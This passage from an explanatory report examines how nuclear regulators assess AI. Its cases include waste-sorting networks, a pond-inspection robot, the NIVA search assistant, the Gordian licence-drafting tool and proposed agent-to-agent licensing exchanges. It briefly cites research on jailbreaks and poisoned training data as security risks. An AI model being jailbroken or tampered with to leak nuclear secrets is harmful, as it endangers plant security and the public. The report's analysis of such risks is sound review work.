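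One proposal for waste was a network that uses video of sludge drops to estimate how runny the sludge is, so that an operator can decide how full to make a storage skip. The preliminary objective is a correct estimate for at least two drops in every set of three. A network that was right on 90 per cent of drops would still miss this objective in about 3 per cent of sets, even if its errors were independent. Errors on drops from the same sludge under the same lights are probably related, which would make misses more common.

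Another network would pick out specific items of waste, and a conventional gamma detector would then check them for radioactivity. The present manual process sends no items to the wrong category, and the owners want to keep that record while working faster. The network detects about 80 per cent of items. As ONR describes the arrangement, the detector can correct a false identification but would not catch an item the network had missed, because it checks only the items the network has identified.

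ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals would be incompatible with British regulation, but said that whether they could meet safety requirements would depend on their detailed design. It suggested strict controls at first, which owners could relax as they measured the system's errors in early operation. This approach is sensible for waste sorting, where errors are frequent enough to count, but not for functions that the plant needs only in rare accidents.

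### A robot in a storage pond

Anderson and Dennis wrote a safety case, with comments from ONR and Sellafield, for a hypothetical robot. The robot would survey a pond more than 10 metres deep where spent nuclear fuel is stored, using a learned image classifier to navigate. The case focuses on one hazard, a collision with the pond or its contents. They estimated the dose from a collision at less than 2 mSv, and considered the same measures suitable for doses up to 20 mSv.

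They offered two ways to control the hazard. The first is a ring of whiskers around the robot. When a whisker touches something, it opens a switch that cuts power to the propellers. This guard is simple enough that engineers can calculate its reliability, and the AI only needs to avoid collisions often enough that the whiskers do not wear out and the operators are not tempted to disable them. However, the guard cannot steer the robot around an obstacle, and a robot without power may be hard to retrieve, which Anderson and Dennis list as a separate hazard.

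In the second method, the robot takes evasive action if either the image classifier or a conventional sensor, such as sonar, detects an obstacle. The safety case makes no reliability claim for the classifier, because Anderson and Dennis did not think one was feasible. A set of written rules determines which action the robot takes. A model checker can run on the actual code and explore every state those rules allow. A timer stops the robot if it takes too long to respond.

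They judged the first method usable immediately but said the second needed better tools, because the available software was academic and depended on Java, which is poorly suited to safety systems that must respond on time. Even the second method derives its assurance from human-written rules, and neither method offers a way to rely on the learned component itself. Several parts of the case are placeholders for documents that only a real project could supply.

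### What the assessors found missing

| Trial | What was missing | What the safety argument relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium monitor | Reasons for thresholds and priors; the accuracy that safety requires | A physics model and maintenance procedures |
| RegLab | Verified, representative data; agreed standards for verification | Diverse barriers around the AI |
| British sandbox, 2023 | A reliability figure; good practice for testing and maintaining AI in service | Strong containment, conventional protection and an assumption that the AI fails |
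| British sandbox, 2026 | Complete requirements; examples of rare defects; real-world data for comparison with alternatives | Later steps in the workflow, such as human review |
| Pond robot | Industrial tools for verifying the robot's reasoning | Whiskers and a switch |

No group obtained a defensible failure probability for a learned component in the plant. Most responded by basing the safety argument on something other than that component, as the dependability approach in the previous section recommends. The reviewers of the sodium monitor instead focused on the monitor and how staff would use it, because that was what the applicant had submitted. Their questions would matter in the other trials too, since operators still need to know where to set an anomaly detector's alarm threshold even when there is a barrier around it.

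In the trials, assessors who had more detail identified more specific gaps. The 2023 group could say only that training data must represent the operating conditions, whereas an assessor with a real proposal can see that the test set contains no sound welds. Regulators therefore have good reason to prefer actual designs to invented ones in future trials.

### Rehearsals and real approvals

None of these reviews gave an owner permission to install AI. In a licence review, the applicant is accountable for the evidence it submits, and the regulator can refuse the application. In the trials, some of the evidence was invented and nobody had to make a licensing decision. ONR states that its findings are not a formal regulatory position and that an independent team would assess any real application.

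The organisers also wanted the trials to help bring AI into use. A government fund meant to encourage AI paid for ONR's second sandbox, whose first stated aim was to accelerate deployment. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had warned the nuclear regulators that many applications fail in its own sandboxes. No application was rejected outright in either nuclear sandbox, though participants did rewrite the problem statements. The trials are therefore better evidence of which questions assessors will ask than of how they will decide.

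Real approvals are scarce. ONR wrote in April 2026 that there were few examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly supporting safety-related functions. Neither its report nor the NRC's November overview names a licensed plant where a trained network performs a safety function.

The nearest precedent is an evaluation the NRC issued in 2000 of software that compares related sensors to find those drifting out of calibration. It is one of the earlier evaluations of machine learning that Dennis recommends as a guide. Plant operators hoped to use the software to recalibrate instruments only when needed, instead of on a fixed schedule. The NRC accepted the general concept with conditions, but operators still had to apply for a licence change for each plant.

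## AI that drafts and searches safety documents

Most of the AI that nuclear plants adopted in 2026 only handles text. It searches old fault reports or helps draft licensing papers, so every scheme that grades AI by autonomy puts it at or near the lowest level. But people use those papers to set up the plant, so a wrong limit in one of them can end up in the protection system.

### Three questions for a tool

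Like an AI tool that drafts or searches safety documents, a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, never runs in the plant, but a fault in it can end up in the trip logic. IEC 61508 therefore classifies development tools by whether they can introduce a fault into the safety software or fail to detect one. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, the classification also depends on how likely it is that something else would catch the tool's error. A tool needs the most evidence when it can introduce or miss a fault and nobody checks its output by other means.

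These questions were written for code, but they work for documents too.

| | Can it introduce a fault? | Can it miss one? | Can people check its output by other means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | Not by listing records, but yes if it also writes a summary | Yes, by leaving out a relevant record | Easily for what it returns; only by a separate search for what it leaves out |
| Draft licence chapter | Yes | Yes, if engineers rely on it to list gaps in the source documents | Yes, by tracing each value to its source and repeating calculations, which is slow |
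| AI review of the chapter | Sometimes, by prompting a wrong correction | Yes, and this is its main risk | Yes, by planting known errors or having people review the same pages |

The grade also depends on what the document controls and what the tool replaces. An error missed by an AI reviewer matters little if engineers still read every page as carefully as before, but if they skip the pages it has passed, it becomes the last check on those pages. An owner could measure the reviewer's detection rate by planting errors for it to find. If it finds all 59 planted errors, the formula for failure-free tests gives a detection rate of at least 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, provided the planted errors resemble the real ones.

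### A search assistant for the whole fleet

The claim that most of the 94 US reactors accepted an offer of AI in 2026 comes from a single IEEE Spectrum article. Slashdot and, in China, IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026) repeated it. The offer was the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which Atomic Canyon and three industry bodies made available in August to all the bodies' member plants.

The evidence for acceptance is weaker. Nuclearn, the other vendor in the article, counts more than 65 American partners, but one of them, NuScale, designs reactors and does not operate any. The only early adopter of NIVA that World Nuclear News names is Constellation Energy, whose 21 reactors are less than a quarter of the fleet.

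The three bodies are the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the Nuclear Energy Institute and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which plant owners review one another's performance. They chose Atomic Canyon in a competition, according to Axios, and helped it develop and validate the tool. NIVA retrieves relevant passages using a model trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC data, then writes an answer from them. One assistant covers guidance and technical reports, and another covers operating experience. According to NEI Magazine, the underlying platform can search a plant's private servers without leaking sensitive data.

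*Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a presentation by EPRI's Robert Austin to an NRC symposium in March, lists the project's sponsors, uses and milestones. It gives no measure of accuracy and labels all its screenshots as unverified output. The pilot lasted six months. Constellation tried the tool, contributed to its design and sat on its oversight committee. Such a pilot is a reasonable way to find out whether staff like the tool, but it does not show how often the tool misses something.

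Users cannot easily tell when NIVA has missed a relevant report. Suppose a technician asks about a valve that sticks in cold weather, and NIVA returns only eight of the ten relevant old reports. The technician can read all eight without learning that the other two exist, and one of those may describe the actual fault. To measure how many reports NIVA misses, INPO could ask experts to find the relevant reports for a sample of questions by hand, then count how many of them NIVA also finds.

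A modest grade seems right for NIVA's current uses, because a plant without NIVA would rely on keyword searches, which also miss things. The troubleshooting assistant now in development would need a higher grade because it would suggest plans for handling degraded equipment. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told IEEE Spectrum that AI should not make decisions that could affect plant operations. But the AI may have shaped most of the decision when a technician follows its suggested plan, even though the technician formally made it.

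### A licence chapter in a day

Everstar, a start-up, makes a drafting tool called Gordian. In March, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had tested Gordian with Everstar, Microsoft and two national laboratories, Idaho and Argonne. The tool converted a preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor, written for the department's own approval process, into the form of an NRC licence application. It produced 208 pages in one day, which the department says typically takes a team four to six weeks.

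Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes Gordian's design. Gordian retrieves passages from three safety analyses written by specialists, NRC records and federal regulations, and cites them in its text. Experts also wrote instructions for each step, which limit the model to material it can cite, specify what each section must contain and require the model to check its own work.

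One expert reviewed the chapter for accuracy, omissions, consistency and grammar, and called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. The department, which was a partner in the test, praised the AI's rigour and its ability to identify gaps in the source documents. Neither account includes the number of errors the expert found or compares the chapter with one that people wrote from the same sources.

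The one day covers only the drafting, and the chapter still needs checking, so the time saved is smaller than the headline suggests. If an expert spent 15 minutes a page comparing the text with its sources, checking 208 pages would take 52 hours, which is still far less than a team's work for a month.

The department also reported that Gordian needed to get better at distinguishing a parameter's safety limit, which the plant must never pass, from its operating range, in which equipment normally runs. A draft that confuses the two can look normal. This weakness is hard to reconcile with the department's assurance that the tool's output is "computed and verified, not inferred".

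Everstar and its partners plan an AI reviewer that would compare drafts with NRC guidance. They also plan a scoring scheme and a pilot on approved safety documents in a secure environment. If the reviewer used the same model and retrieved the same passages as the drafting AI, it could repeat that AI's mistakes.

### Software agents on both sides of a review

After a company applies for a licence, NRC reviewers send it formal requests for additional information, and each round usually takes 60 to 90 days. In *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) propose that AI agents handle much of this exchange. The Energy Department funded the work, which comes from Argonne and Idaho national laboratories.

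Each side would keep its own agents and private documents. Everything the agents sent each other would go into a signed, permanent record that authorised people could monitor in real time. The agents could settle routine questions between themselves, but a formal request or submission would need a named person's cryptographic signature. Dave and colleagues would require every binding technical statement to cite a source, because a hallucination, once signed, would stay in the record permanently.

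Dave and colleagues tested the design on a mock review of Argonne's sodium monitor, which the NRC had examined in its own trial. In one exchange, the regulator's agent asked about the monitor's alarm settings and closed the matter in under two minutes. In another, it found that the formal test reports were unfinished and drafted a formal request for a person to approve. Dave and colleagues built both agents and report no independent assessment of the answers.

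An engineer might have questioned a figure in the first exchange. The applicant's agent gave a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent, a window of 100 one-second samples and a rate of less than one false alarm a day. If the monitor makes one decision per window, it makes 864 a day, and about nine of them would be false alarms. The numbers would agree if the monitor made decisions much less often, but the regulator's agent did not ask how often it makes them. The proposal does not require anyone to sign off routine exchanges like this one.

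#### Where the savings come from

The measure of success is a modelled saving. The model starts with a total labour cost of about $89 million, based on 4,000 requests at an average of 89 hours each and $250 an hour. It then subtracts the share of labour that agents might replace.

| | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional review | $89 million | 42 months |
| Each side uses AI separately | $54 million to $73 million | 21 months |
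| Agents communicate directly | $21 million to $44 million | 15 months |

Fifteen months would meet the 18-month limit in Executive Order 14300. But the shares of labour that agents replace are the authors' own estimates, which they compared with studies of consultants and programmers. In the middle scenario, agents replace 72 per cent of the labour on complex requests, such as repeating the analysis of an accident. Those requests account for $49 million of the $61 million saved. Routine and standard requests, the kind the agents settled between themselves in the demonstration, account for less than $3 million of the savings.

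Dave and colleagues also point out that 95 per cent of the 1,236 NRC documents they analysed had no blocking issue. In their scheme, a blocking issue is something like waiting for a vendor's data, so a request without one can still need months of engineering.

Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, overstates the saving by comparing the middle scenario, $28 million and 15 months, with $500 million and seven years. The $500 million is what NuScale spent on its whole design application, while the $28 million covers only handling requests. This comparison gives a saving of 94 per cent, but the saving against the paper's own baseline is 68 per cent. The model also omits the cost of a wrong answer that both agents accept.

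### The case against generative AI in licensing

In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that language models should not write licensing documents. The replies in this table come from descriptions of the tools, because the developers and agencies were not answering the report directly.

| Premise | Evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing exists so that those responsible for the risks understand and control them; documents are only a means | British safety principles require owners to demonstrate this understanding | Experts design and validate, and AI only speeds up the work between |
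| Language models make subtle, convincing errors | Low scores on factual questions; large drops when researchers reword medical questions | The tools cite their sources and follow experts' instructions |
| Nobody has shown that they can write sound safety arguments | A NASA literature review from March 2025 | An expert accepted Everstar's chapter as a first draft |
| Reviewers trust fluent text too readily | Research on automation bias | A named person must sign binding documents |
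| Careful checking would take longer than writing | A trial in which AI made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower | One day of drafting replaces weeks of work |
| The models could leak nuclear secrets or be tampered with | Research on jailbreaks and poisoned training data | Some tools run on a plant's own servers; agents would label sensitive messages |

The error rates are the weakest part of the case, because they come from outdated models. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a 2024 OpenAI test on which GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude scored below 50 per cent, but the test's designers chose questions that an earlier model had got wrong. The models also had to answer from memory, whereas a drafting tool has the source documents. The programming trial used tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence about the much more capable tools of late 2026. Guerra and Khlaaf also say that OpenAI has conceded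 that hallucinations cannot be eliminated, but OpenAI's summary of that research said that models can avoid them by declining to answer when unsure.

The comparison of these scores with the "95–99 percent" reliability expected of nuclear systems is also misleading. A score on factual questions is not a probability of failure on demand, and many protection systems need reliability far above 99 per cent.

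Even a low error rate can leave mistakes in a long document. Suppose a 208-page chapter contains ten technical values per page, or 2,080 in all. If the model gets 99.9 per cent of them right, it would make about two mistakes and have a one-in-eight chance of making none. At 99.99 per cent, roughly one chapter in five would contain a mistake. People make mistakes too, so a fair test would give people and the model the same sources and count the errors in both drafts. The published accounts of the Everstar trial do not include such a count.

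The premises about reviewers matter more. An expert who reads quickly may miss a convincing error, but checking everything uses up much of the time saved. The 52-hour estimate above suggests that careful checking can still take less time than drafting, at least when the task is rearranging an existing analysis. Checking would probably take much longer if the model had also chosen which accidents to consider, because an expert cannot find a missing accident by following citations.

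The first premise also separates these two tasks. In the Everstar trial, specialists had already analysed the reactor, so the tool did not do that thinking for them. But if a model writes the original safety argument, the owner may get an acceptable document without anyone having worked out why the plant is safe. Guerra and Khlaaf are right to object to this use, but their case against using AI to search records or reformat documents is much weaker.

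Their security concern is still unresolved for all these uses. The Everstar trial used only publicly available documents, so it did not test how the tool would protect sensitive ones.

### Documents that nobody understands

Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, argues that automation can make safety documents faster to produce and more consistent while fewer people understand the system they describe. Because the document is coherent, reviewers assume that they have understood it. Psychologists call a related error the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they know how something works until they have to explain it step by step.

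Safety cases written by people can have this problem too. The one for the Nimrod aircraft missed a fatal hazard. But people who write a case themselves have many chances to notice that something does not make sense.

Bloomfield is not opposed to automation, and has worked on software that assembles safety cases from reusable patterns of reasoning. He lists five ways in which such automation could fail:

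- A language model may produce plausible errors that reviewers struggle to detect.
- Engineers may not yet have written the reusable patterns for their field.
- Checking a pattern may be as hard as reviewing the whole case.
- Reviewers given a finished case may skip the discussions in which they would have discovered its problems.
- The case may be consistent but lose touch with how the plant really operates.

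His first remedy is an Understanding Basis, a structured argument that the people making a decision understand enough to make it. It would set out the evidence, the simplifications in their models and the remaining doubts. It would also include "designed friction", pauses and prompts that make reviewers question the reasoning before accepting it.

The second is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which each participant explains what they understand, why they consider it sufficient and what still worries them. Others can then challenge the statement. For example, an engineer responsible for a pressure trip would explain which accident determines the limit and how much margin covers sensor error.

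An obvious weakness is that a language model could write both documents. Bloomfield suggests tests that would be harder to fake, such as giving reviewers a plausible but flawed argument, or asking them to defend the case without automated help. These tests use some of the time AI is supposed to save. He describes the work as preliminary and has not tried the remedies on a real project, so their benefit is unproven. Still, asking an engineer to explain a number aloud takes little effort, and a regulator could start doing it without waiting for the rest of the method.

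### A wrong limit on its way into the plant

A hypothetical example shows which checks would catch an error like Gordian's. Suppose a reactor's safety analysis requires pressure to stay below 170 bar. Engineers allow 5 bar for sensor error and delay, so the reactor should trip at 165 bar. The same source document also lists a coolant pump's maximum operating pressure as 180 bar.

An AI tool drafts the licence chapter and gives 180 bar as the safety limit, citing the right page. Months after the chapter is approved, an engineer takes the limit from the chapter, subtracts 5 bar and specifies a trip at 175 bar. Technicians enter that figure in all four channels.

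| Check | Would it catch the error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software confirms that the cited page contains the figure | No | The page does contain "180 bar" |
| A reviewer reads the chapter for consistency | No | The chapter uses 180 bar throughout |
| An engineer opens the source and reads what the figure describes | Yes | It is the pump's operating range |
| A second AI reviews the chapter using the same passages | Perhaps | It may confuse the two figures in the same way |
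| The responsible engineer has to explain the limit | Probably | No accident analysis supports 180 bar |
| A colleague checks the trip calculation against the chapter | No | 180 − 5 is 175 |
| Analysts simulate the accident with a trip at 175 bar and use the limit in the original analysis | Yes | Pressure exceeds 170 bar |
| Technicians test the installed channels | No | All four trip at 175 bar, as specified |

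A separate trip on high temperature might still shut the reactor down in time, but it would not reveal the wrong pressure setting.

A check catches such errors only if it uses information from outside the draft. If three people independently go back to the source and each catches 80 per cent of the errors, only one error in 125 gets past all three. If they compare their work with the chapter instead, they miss all of them, however careful they are.

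Under a graded approach, engineers could trace every one of the 2,080 values that determines a trip setting or another safety limit, and only a sample of the rest. If 40 values determined such limits and each took a quarter of an hour to trace, tracing those 40 would take ten hours.
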